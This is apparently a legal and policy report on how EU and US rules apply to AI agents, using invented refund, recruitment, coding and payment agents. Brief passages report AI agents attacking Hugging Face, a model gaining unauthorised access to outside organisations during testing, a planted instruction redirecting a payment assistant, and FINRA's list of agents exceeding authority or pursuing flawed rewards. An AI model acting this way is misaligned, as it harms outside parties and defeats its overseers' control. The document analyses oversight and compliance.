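The Act classifies a system by its intended use, as the provider describes it in instructions, marketing and technical documents. This works well for a product sold to screen job applicants, but less well for an assistant that can both book flights and sort job applications, because the provider may have had neither task in mind.

Under the general part of the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, if a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. The provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category by describing the system vaguely. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service does not help if the provider's advertisements show the system choosing job candidates.

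But if regulators applied this rule strictly, many general assistants would become high-risk systems, even for customers who only use them to summarise meetings. Providers would have a strong reason to explicitly exclude every Annex III use. Through Article 25, these exclusions would shift the burden to deployers, who know much less about how the model behaves.

An agent can also end up in a high-risk use that nobody chose. For example, a manager might ask an assistant to clear an inbox that contains 30 job applications. If the assistant replies politely to the weaker ones and flags the rest, it has put 30 people through an automated selection that the provider never intended and the manager never requested. The Act classifies systems before they go on the market, so its classification is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges during a task.

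Nannini and colleagues accept that the Act covers agents, and think lawmakers deliberately left out a legal definition because they chose to regulate systems rather than architectures. They are concerned instead that an agent's behaviour can change after its provider has assessed it. The Act distinguishes changes that the provider planned for from a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. If an agent adapts through its memory, its tools or feedback on its own actions, and nobody can trace how, the provider cannot tell whether the agent is still the one it assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

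This conclusion does not rule out every high-risk agent. A recruitment agent with a fixed model version, a short list of tools, no long-term memory and complete logs might well comply. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, and fairly complained that the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, had published no guidance specifically on agents. The transparency guidelines have since filled part of that gap, but they do not cover drift. The paper also cites a report in which The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, predicted that the Act's technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

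The Commission is right that the existing definitions cover agents, but this does not settle how to classify them. The purpose test gives clear results for the three invented deployments, which each have one job, but unclear results for general assistants. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start by listing all of an agent's actions, data, connected systems and affected people. A deployer's register already contains most of this information, and the deployer should classify each agent in it by what staff actually use it for, even when the supplier's brochure suggests a lower-risk category.

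### Personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to all three agents, whatever their category under the AI Act. It assigns duties to a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and to a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shop is the controller for its refund agent, and the software firm that supplies the agent is normally a processor. Their contract must require the firm to handle the data only on the shop's documented instructions. If the firm uses customers' messages to train models for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

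An agent makes it harder for a controller to control what happens to personal data, because the agent chooses some of the steps. If the refund agent put a customer's name and complaint into a web search, the shop would disclose personal data to the search company without any employee deciding to. The GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into the systems they use, and the simplest way to do so here is not to give the agent access to web search.

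The purpose limitation principle allows an organisation to collect personal data only for specified purposes, and restricts its use for incompatible ones. A customer who sends a photograph of a broken kettle expects the shop to use it to assess the claim, not to gather marketing information from the kitchen in the background. An agent's long-term memory makes such reuse easy, which is another reason to separate its memories by purpose. The related data minimisation principle limits the data to what is necessary for the task. The coding agent, for example, can usually test a repair with invented customer records.

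Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. This includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so the employer needs an assessment for its recruitment agent now, not in December 2027. The assessment must describe the processing, justify why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the employer must consult the data protection authority before the processing starts.

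The employer may also want to test whether its agent disadvantages disabled applicants or those of a particular ethnic origin. To do so, it needs sensitive data that the GDPR normally forbids it to use. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had a legal basis under the AI Act for using such data in these tests. The July amendment extended that basis to deployers and to other AI systems, but it does not require the tests. According to Orrick, the organisation must show that using the data is strictly necessary, consider synthetic or less sensitive data first, restrict access and delete the data in good time.

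### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

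In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by having someone approve an agent's output. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for that person. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation of the score, because the lender could not explain it and SCHUFA would not have had to.

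The same reasoning probably applies to recruitment. Suppose 5,000 people apply, the agent ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications. The recruiter may think hard about those 50, but the ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 4,950. If the employer's supplier calculates the ranking as a service, the supplier might also be making decisions under Article 22, as SCHUFA was. To avoid automated decisions of this kind, a recruiter would need to look at some of the low-ranked applications and have the authority, information and time to depart from the ranking.

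The employer could try to rely on the contract exception instead. Joint guidance from European data protection authorities accepts that automated shortlisting may be necessary when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. This employer would have a weaker case, because it receives 5,000 a year across all its vacancies. It would also have to keep sensitive data, such as a disability mentioned in a CV, from influencing the decision unless a stricter exception applied.

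The refund agent's case is less clear. A refused €64 claim is a small matter for most people, but a customer with a faulty product may have a legal right to the money. The shop can let customers ask a clerk to review any refusal, as its register already provides, instead of arguing about whether a refusal has a "legal effect".

People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that an organisation must explain, in a way the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. An agent's own account of its reasons, like the PocketOS agent's "confession", is a poor basis for this explanation. The employer needs fixed criteria and a record of how the agent scored the person on each one.

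In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package that includes changes to the GDPR. One would allow an automated decision under the contract exception even if a person could have made it, which would strengthen the employer's case considerably. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR part when White & Case reviewed the package in summer 2026, so an organisation should plan around the current text.

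### Financial, security and product rules

Three further EU laws apply to some agents because of who runs them or what they produce.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment institutions and most other financial firms. It requires them to manage the risks of their information technology, including technology they buy from others. If a bank deployed the refund agent to settle card disputes, it would have to list the supplier in a register and include rights such as access and audit in the contract. DORA does not apply to the online shop merely because it takes card payments. It could affect the software company indirectly if the company's customers include banks.

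NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that member states implement in national law, covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health, cloud services and online marketplaces. A shop counts as a marketplace only if it hosts other sellers. The software company probably falls under NIS2 if it provides a cloud service and is large enough. Its managers must then approve and oversee security measures, including measures for suppliers. These measures should cover an agent with access to the live database. The Commission has also proposed amendments to NIS2, which White & Case described as still under negotiation.

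The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as connected devices and downloadable software. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of the others begin on 11 December 2027. These duties apply to the manufacturer, not to an organisation that only uses the product. If the coding agent writes part of an app that customers install, the software company is as responsible for the app's security as if its engineers had written all the code. The Act mostly does not cover software that runs only on the company's own servers.

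### The first enforcement test

The Commission's first known inquiries under its new powers concern the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026; Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient.

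On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Officially, the Commission had only requested information from the two companies and was assessing their replies. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

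Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The outcome may therefore depend on whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world one when the agent escapes, and on whether the companies had already released the models involved. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

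Any investigation would concern the companies' duties as model providers, so it would not directly affect the shop or the employer. The exclusion lets the software company test a new coding agent on a copy of its systems without triggering the AI Act, but the company should not expect the exclusion to cover tests on its live service.

### The three deployments compared

| | Refund agent | Recruitment agent | Coding agent |
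|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's role under the AI Act | Deployer | Deployer | Provider and deployer |
| High-risk? | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness | Yes, even if a recruiter approves each decision | No, unless it is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| AI Act duties now | Support staff's AI literacy; check that the supplier's AI notice reaches customers | Support staff's AI literacy; check that the supplier's AI notice reaches applicants; no emotion recognition | Support staff's AI literacy; AI notice if the agent contacts customers |
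| AI Act duties from 2 December 2027 | No high-risk duties | Article 26; Article 27 only if the employer is a public body or provides public services; explanations under Article 86 at the latest by then | No high-risk duties |
| GDPR | Supplier contract; limits on reuse of data; human review of refusals | Impact assessment before use; Article 22 safeguards; meaningful explanations | Keep customer records out of tests; restrict access to the live database |
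| DORA | Only if a financial firm runs it | Only if a financial firm runs it | Indirectly, through contracts with financial customers |
| NIS2 | Only if the shop hosts other sellers and is large enough | Depends on the employer's sector and size | Probably, if the company provides a cloud service and is large enough |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No manufacturer's duties for the shop | No manufacturer's duties for the employer | Yes, for software that customers install |

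## What United States federal law and regulators require

No US federal statute specifically governs the deployment of AI agents, and the United States has no counterpart to the risk categories in the EU's AI Act. An organisation therefore has to work out which older laws apply to the task it has given its agent. Most of these laws bind a business, employer or lender whatever tools it uses. Some states have added statutes on automated decisions, which the next section covers.

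Banks are under the closest federal supervision, so the fourth invented example is a bank's payment agent. It takes customers' instructions in the bank's app, pays their bills and handles their complaints about payments.

| Agent | Main federal rules | What they chiefly require |
|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Federal Trade Commission Act | Truthful statements to customers; no substantial harm that customers cannot avoid |
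| Recruitment agent | Civil rights statutes; Fair Credit Reporting Act if it uses outside reports | No unlawful discrimination; a copy of the report before a rejection |
| Coding agent | Federal Trade Commission Act; criminal law on computer access | Security that matches the company's promises; no access to systems without permission |
| Payment agent | Electronic Fund Transfer Act; bank supervision | Prompt correction of wrong payments; sound control of risks |

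### Unfair and deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent. If the refund agent tells customers that they have 14 days to return goods when they have 30, the shop has misled them, even though no employee wrote the message. The FTC is unlikely to pursue one wrong email, but an agent can send the same email to thousands of people.

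Companies can also deceive people about the agent itself. A shop that promises human review of every refusal breaks the law if nobody reviews them. The software company could also break the law if it advertises secure backups that its coding agent can delete.

A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 3% of its 10,000 monthly requests, at an average of €40. Together, those 300 customers lose €12,000 a month, and small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. Whether they could have avoided the loss depends largely on how easily they can reach a clerk. The shop could argue that the agent pays everyone else faster, but the agent does not need to refuse valid claims to pay the others quickly.

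The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid shows what the FTC may expect of a deployer. Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff followed or confronted some of them. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not properly tested the system's accuracy, trained its staff or monitored false matches. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. The system was not an agent, but the FTC blamed the company that used it even though outside vendors had supplied it.

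The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order. It has no authority over banks, and banking regulators enforce Section 5 against them instead.

### Decisions about jobs

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes protect people aged 40 and over and people with disabilities. An employer can break Title VII without meaning to, through what lawyers call disparate impact. The case proceeds in three steps:

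1. The applicant shows that a selection method rejects one group disproportionately.
2. The employer must then show that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to adopt.

In 1978, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for the first step, treating a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of a problem. If the recruitment agent invites 12% of men and 9% of women to interview, the ratio is 0.75, so the employer should investigate. The ratio can mislead when there are few applicants, and a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee that the method is lawful.

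In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement. The order lowers the risk of a government case, but it cannot repeal a statute, and rejected applicants can still sue. An employer that stops testing its agent because of the order would also lose the evidence it needs to defend itself.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer generally cannot ask applicants whether they have a disability before making a job offer. A lawyer can check a fixed application form once, but a recruitment agent writes its own emails. If an applicant explains a gap in a CV by mentioning an illness, the agent might ask about the diagnosis. The employer should restrict the agent to approved questions and send applicants' replies that mention an illness to a recruiter.

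An agent can also break the law by acting too quickly. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report must send the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of the report. An agent that sends a rejection as soon as it reads the report leaves the applicant no chance to correct a mistake.

### Credit, payments and health records

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Its rules generally require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, and a low score is not a sufficient reason. If an agent handles the application, the lender therefore needs a record of the factors that decided the case, not an explanation that the model wrote afterwards.

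The Electronic Fund Transfer Act applies to electronic payments from consumers' accounts. If the payment agent pays $640 instead of $64, the customer generally has 60 days from the statement to report the error. The bank must investigate within ten business days, but can usually take up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money first. A dispute with the agent's supplier does not extend these deadlines.

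The rules are less clear when the customer uses an agent. Suppose someone gives an AI assistant such as Dots their bank login, and a planted instruction makes it pay a stranger. The Act limits a customer's liability for unauthorised payments, but customers who give a card or code to another person generally bear the cost of what that person does with it, until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The bank could argue that this exception applies because the customer shared the login, while the customer could respond that an assistant is not a person and that the stranger never had permission.

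Federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, apply to health insurers, most health care providers and the suppliers that handle patients' records for them. A hospital that gives an outside company's agent access to those records needs a contract that requires the company to protect them. For many purposes, the hospital must also limit the agent to the minimum information necessary, which is difficult if the agent can search every record. HIPAA does not normally cover an illness mentioned in a job applicant's CV, because the organisation receives that information in its role as an employer.

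### How the banking guidance leaves agents out

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing the risks of statistical models. Banks built departments around it, with lists of models, regular validation and independent reviewers. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13.

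Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the new guidance is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while the old guidance was most relevant to those with at least $1 billion. The new guidance also drops detailed instructions, such as those on keeping the people who validate a model separate from those who build it. Supervisors will not criticise banks merely for departing from the new text.

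A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. Regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. Consumer protection law also still applies, so the bank using the payment agent must correct the agent's wrong payments.

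SR 26-2 still covers conventional models when an agent uses them. If the payment agent checks a statistical fraud score before it pays, the guidance covers the score but not the agent. A bank that follows only the guidance could carefully validate the score and never test whether the agent ignores it.

In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

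### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework to help examiners review banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI, including ordinary systems.

The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use of AI by its possible consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

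The framework groups 16 components under six headings. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes most of them in detail. A bank could prepare for questions about its payment agent like this:

| Heading | What an examiner may consider | What the bank could show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the agent may do, and who or what may start it | It pays known billers when a customer asks, and cannot add new ones |
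| Risk | The consequences of failure, and whether the bank can reverse them | A high rating, because payments are often hard to recover |
| Control | Human involvement, access and security | A limit on each payment, and customer approval above it |
| Oversight | Who is accountable, and whether monitoring catches rare but serious events | A named owner who receives alerts about unusual payments |
| Resilience | How the bank would contain a failure and keep working | A tested way to suspend the agent while customers pay through the ordinary menu |
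| Assurance | Tests, records, supplier checks and independent review | Auditors compare a sample of the agent's logs with actual payments |

The framework distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who monitors the agent and can intervene. Monitoring counts only if that person has the authority and practical ability to stop the agent. At PocketOS, nobody would have had time to stop it.

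The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework for bank examiners, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). It is still sensible for banks to read the framework, because their examiners may take questions from it.

### Freedom or exposure

Bankers disagree about what the gap in SR 26-2 means. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. The opinion article accepts that the 2011 guidance was poorly suited to language models and that applying it rigidly was slowing sensible projects. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says that the new guidance also recognises the risk of not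 using models.

Both articles nevertheless warn banks against treating the exclusion as permission to do nothing. The first argues that examiners will still want to know how a bank tests its agents and who can challenge them. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the 2011 guidance was legally a rule despite its label. That conclusion is weaker evidence that SR 26-2 is a rule, because SR 26-2 says that non-compliance will not lead to criticism.

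Examiners' actions since April support the warning. The OCC and the Federal Reserve have asked about AI governance, suppliers and "kill switches" in routine examinations (Tolomia, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, has now given them suggested questions and risk tiers (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026).

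However, a poor answer may have few immediate consequences. The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general want Congress to tighten control of agentic AI, Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

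A bank's freedom is therefore mostly in choosing how and how often to test its payment agent. It does not have to copy procedures designed for credit scores, but it remains responsible for the payments. After a large loss, it would have to explain its choices and could not say that it had followed the regulators' instructions.

### Brokerage firms and Rule 3110

FINRA, the brokerage regulator, discussed agents for the first time in its 2026 oversight report, which it released in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, lists these risks:

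- an agent acts without a person's approval;
- it exceeds the authority that its user meant to give it;
- its many steps make the outcome hard to trace;
- it stores, discloses or misuses sensitive data;
- it lacks the specialist knowledge for the task;
- it pursues a badly designed reward at investors' expense.

AI agents also have the problems of generative AI, such as bias and invented facts. An agent rewarded based on trading commission could trade far more than a client needs.

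In January 2026 FINRA followed up with observations from its talks with firms. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes six types of agent that firms are starting to explore: those that talk to customers, write software, detect fraud, watch for market abuse, run office processes or execute trades. The publication creates no new duties, so the existing rules matter most.

FINRA Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. FINRA wrote the rule for the people who work at a firm. An AI agent cannot take a licensing exam or answer to a manager, so the firm has to supervise the agent's actions through the staff who set it up and oversee it.

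A firm that lets an agent execute clients' orders should have written procedures that name a qualified supervisor and state which orders the agent may place. It also needs records that let the supervisor check the trades themselves, not just the agent's summary. FINRA suggests monitoring what the agent can access, deciding when a person must approve its actions, tracking what it does and restricting its behaviour. FINRA offers these only as considerations, but a firm that had ignored all four would struggle to argue after a loss that its supervisory system was reasonable.

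A separate Securities and Exchange Commission rule is stricter. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits. These limits work like the shop's cap on refunds.

Agents that supervise other activity need supervision too. If a surveillance agent dismisses 9,700 of 10,000 alerts about suspicious trades, checking only the remaining 300 will not show whether it wrongly dismissed any of the others. The firm should have someone review a random sample of the dismissed alerts. FINRA says that firms relying on generative AI for supervision may consider the AI's integrity, reliability and accuracy in their policies.

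### NIST's standards for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards that could eventually make these checks more consistent. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into agents' security and identity.

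The identity work addresses the problem that a valid key does not show whom an agent is acting for. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. According to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper drew more than 600 responses and NIST plans a demonstration. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes the project as potential and invites comments on its scope.

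NIST is also preparing control overlays, which select and adapt controls from its catalogue for all computer systems to suit one kind of system. It has proposed separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, and has released an annotated outline for predictive AI. The overlays concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so following one would not show that a recruitment agent treats applicants fairly.

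Neither project appears to have produced a finished standard for agents by December 2026, so a supplier that advertises a "NIST-compliant agent" should have to say which document it means.

Voluntary standards can still become hard to avoid. The law firm Pillsbury expects NIST's work on agents to influence purchasing requirements, checks on suppliers and perhaps supervision. For example, a bank buying software from the company with the coding agent could require a separate identity for every agent that can reach the bank's data. Once the company signs the contract, the bank can enforce that requirement, even though NIST cannot. An examiner might then ask other banks why their suppliers do less. If the company falsely tells customers that it follows a NIST standard, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive.

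### Duties on those who develop the models

Some federal AI policy concerns the companies that train the most powerful models, not those that deploy agents. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which these developers can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

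The shop, the employer and the bank have nothing to submit under this framework. Neither does the software company, because it built its coding agent on a rented model. The company would also learn little about its own agent from government testing of that model, because the agent's risks depend largely on the tools and credentials the company has added.

The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use agents to obtain data unlawfully. The main federal offence requires intentional access without authorisation, so the software company would not normally commit it if its coding agent accidentally accessed a customer's system. The company's position would be much worse if an engineer noticed the access and let the agent continue.

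## What American states require, and whether Congress may override them

Several American states have passed AI laws of a kind that Congress has not. Most of these laws apply when software makes or shapes a decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. None of the state laws described here mentions AI agents, so an organisation has to compare each law's definitions with what its agent does. The two most detailed sets of rules, Colorado's and California's, start to apply to deployers on 1 January 2027.

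### What Colorado dropped

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law omits the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes. Deployers must instead tell people about automated decisions, explain bad outcomes and offer a way to challenge them.

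An employer could therefore comply with SB 26-189 without testing whether its recruitment agent disadvantages disabled applicants. If it does, the employer may still be breaking discrimination law, and compliance with SB 26-189 is no defence.

### Which agents the Colorado law covers

Three definitions in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* determine whether the law covers an agent:

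- **Automated decision-making technology (ADMT)** processes personal data and produces output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual.
- **A consequential decision** affects a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial or lending services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits. It can also concern pay or price, if the terms are likely to limit that access.
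- **To materially influence** a decision, the output must be more than a trivial factor in it and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

The recruitment agent meets all three definitions because its ranking of CVs determines who gets an interview. The law does not cover the agent's routine scheduling or its communication of decisions.

Colorado's law excludes a general assistant if nobody intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit that use. If a manager asks the assistant to pick the best ten of 80 CVs, the employer probably loses this exclusion and becomes a deployer. Under the EU's AI Act, the employer would also take on the developer's duties, but Colorado exempts tools that an organisation adapts only for internal use. The assistant's developer has to provide documentation only for uses it marketed or agreed to, so the employer might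 have to explain a ranking without any right to the information it needs.

### A rejected applicant in Colorado

Suppose a Denver resident applies to the employer in February 2027. The law would apply like this:

1. **Notice.** Before using the agent, the employer must clearly tell applicants that it uses ADMT in the decision and how they can learn more. A prominent notice on the application page is enough.
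2. **Adverse outcome.** On 1 March the agent ranks the applicant 412th of 600 and sends a rejection. This counts as an adverse outcome because it denies the applicant selection for a job.
3. **Explanation.** By 31 March the employer must describe the decision and the agent's role in plain language, and explain the applicant's rights. It must also provide a simple way to ask for the agent's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.
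4. **Correction.** The applicant requests the data and finds that the agent recorded six years of experience instead of ten. The applicant can have this fact corrected, but not the rank, because the right does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
5. **Human review.** The applicant asks a person to reconsider. The reviewer needs training, the authority to change the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the ranking. They must look at the relevant evidence, such as the CV itself, and must not default to the agent's answer.

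The last step matters most to the applicant, because correcting the number does not by itself reverse the rejection. Human review does not guarantee an interview either, and the law does not specify what should happen if someone else already has the job.

The employer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the law does not define. If the agent rejects 4,950 people a year, 2% of them ask for a review, and each review takes 15 minutes, the employer would spend about 25 hours a year on reviews. It would struggle to argue that offering them is commercially unreasonable.

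The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) shows how specific an explanation might have to be. Naming a credit score and length of employment would be enough, but citing the deployer's "internal standards or policies" would not. If a score was a main reason for the outcome, the deployer would have to disclose it. A deployer that could not explain how the technology influenced a decision would be in breach. The state revised the draft in October, so the employer should check these details against the final rules.

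### Exemptions and enforcement

Small organisations and non-profits must also comply (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The law largely exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy rules, and treats insurers as compliant if they follow Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms. Neither provision covers hiring. A hospital must therefore comply when an agent screens applicants for nursing jobs, even though it is exempt from most of the law when an agent helps to plan treatment. Lenders can include the information Colorado requires in the notices they already send under federal credit law.

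Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure duties and consumer rights. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the organisation first gets 60 days to correct it, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This provision expires in 2030. Rejected applicants cannot sue under SB 26-189, but they can still sue for discrimination.

SB 26-189 makes a violation a deceptive trade practice, for which Colorado's consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. An employer that failed to send explanations to 100 applicants could in theory owe $2 million. But the state will probably pursue few cases, because the legislature gave the Department of Law only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

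### The unfinished rules and the xAI lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The office published drafts in August and October and held a hearing on 26 October, but does not appear to have issued final rules by early December. The text of the law sets a start date that does not depend on the rules, although Davis Polk treats it as dependent on them.

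The most disputed question is when an agent "materially influences" a decision that a person also reviewed. In August the attorney general asked the public to choose between two tests. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the choice would decide whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes a presumption in the October draft. An output is presumed to have influenced the decision if it concerned the person the decision was about, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matched the result. A deployer can rebut this with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information.

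Crenshaw objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation, because a careful recruiter who independently agrees with the agent would trigger it. That is true, but having no presumption would be worse for applicants. If a recruiter and an agent agree in 95% of cases, the recruiter may be careful or may be approving everything, and only the employer has the records that could show which. The presumption is reasonable as long as brief notes made at the time are enough to rebut it.

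Business groups also asked for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls for Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and two consumer groups wanted stronger rules. The attorney general has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw notes that this promise would not bind the office later.

A lawsuit makes the new law's start date somewhat uncertain. xAI, which develops the Grok models, challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law while the state prepared its replacement, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could delay the new law too. In late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the start date, so employers have reason to prepare for it.

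### California's privacy rules

California's rules come from regulations under its main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. They cover a business if its annual revenue is above about $28 million, if it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or if it earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Employees and job applicants count as consumers. A start-up with 20 staff might therefore have duties in Colorado but none in California.

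From 1 January 2027 a covered business that uses ADMT for a "significant decision" must do three things, according to Zweifel-Keegan:

- give people a notice, when it collects their information or earlier, that explains how the system works and what happens if they opt out;
- let them opt out, or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision;
- tell them on request how the system processed their information, what it produced and how the business used the result.

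Significant decisions are those about jobs, education, housing, lending and health care, but not insurance or public benefits. A business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal for a hiring tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer would need test results to rely on this exception. It would still have to give applicants the notice and the information.

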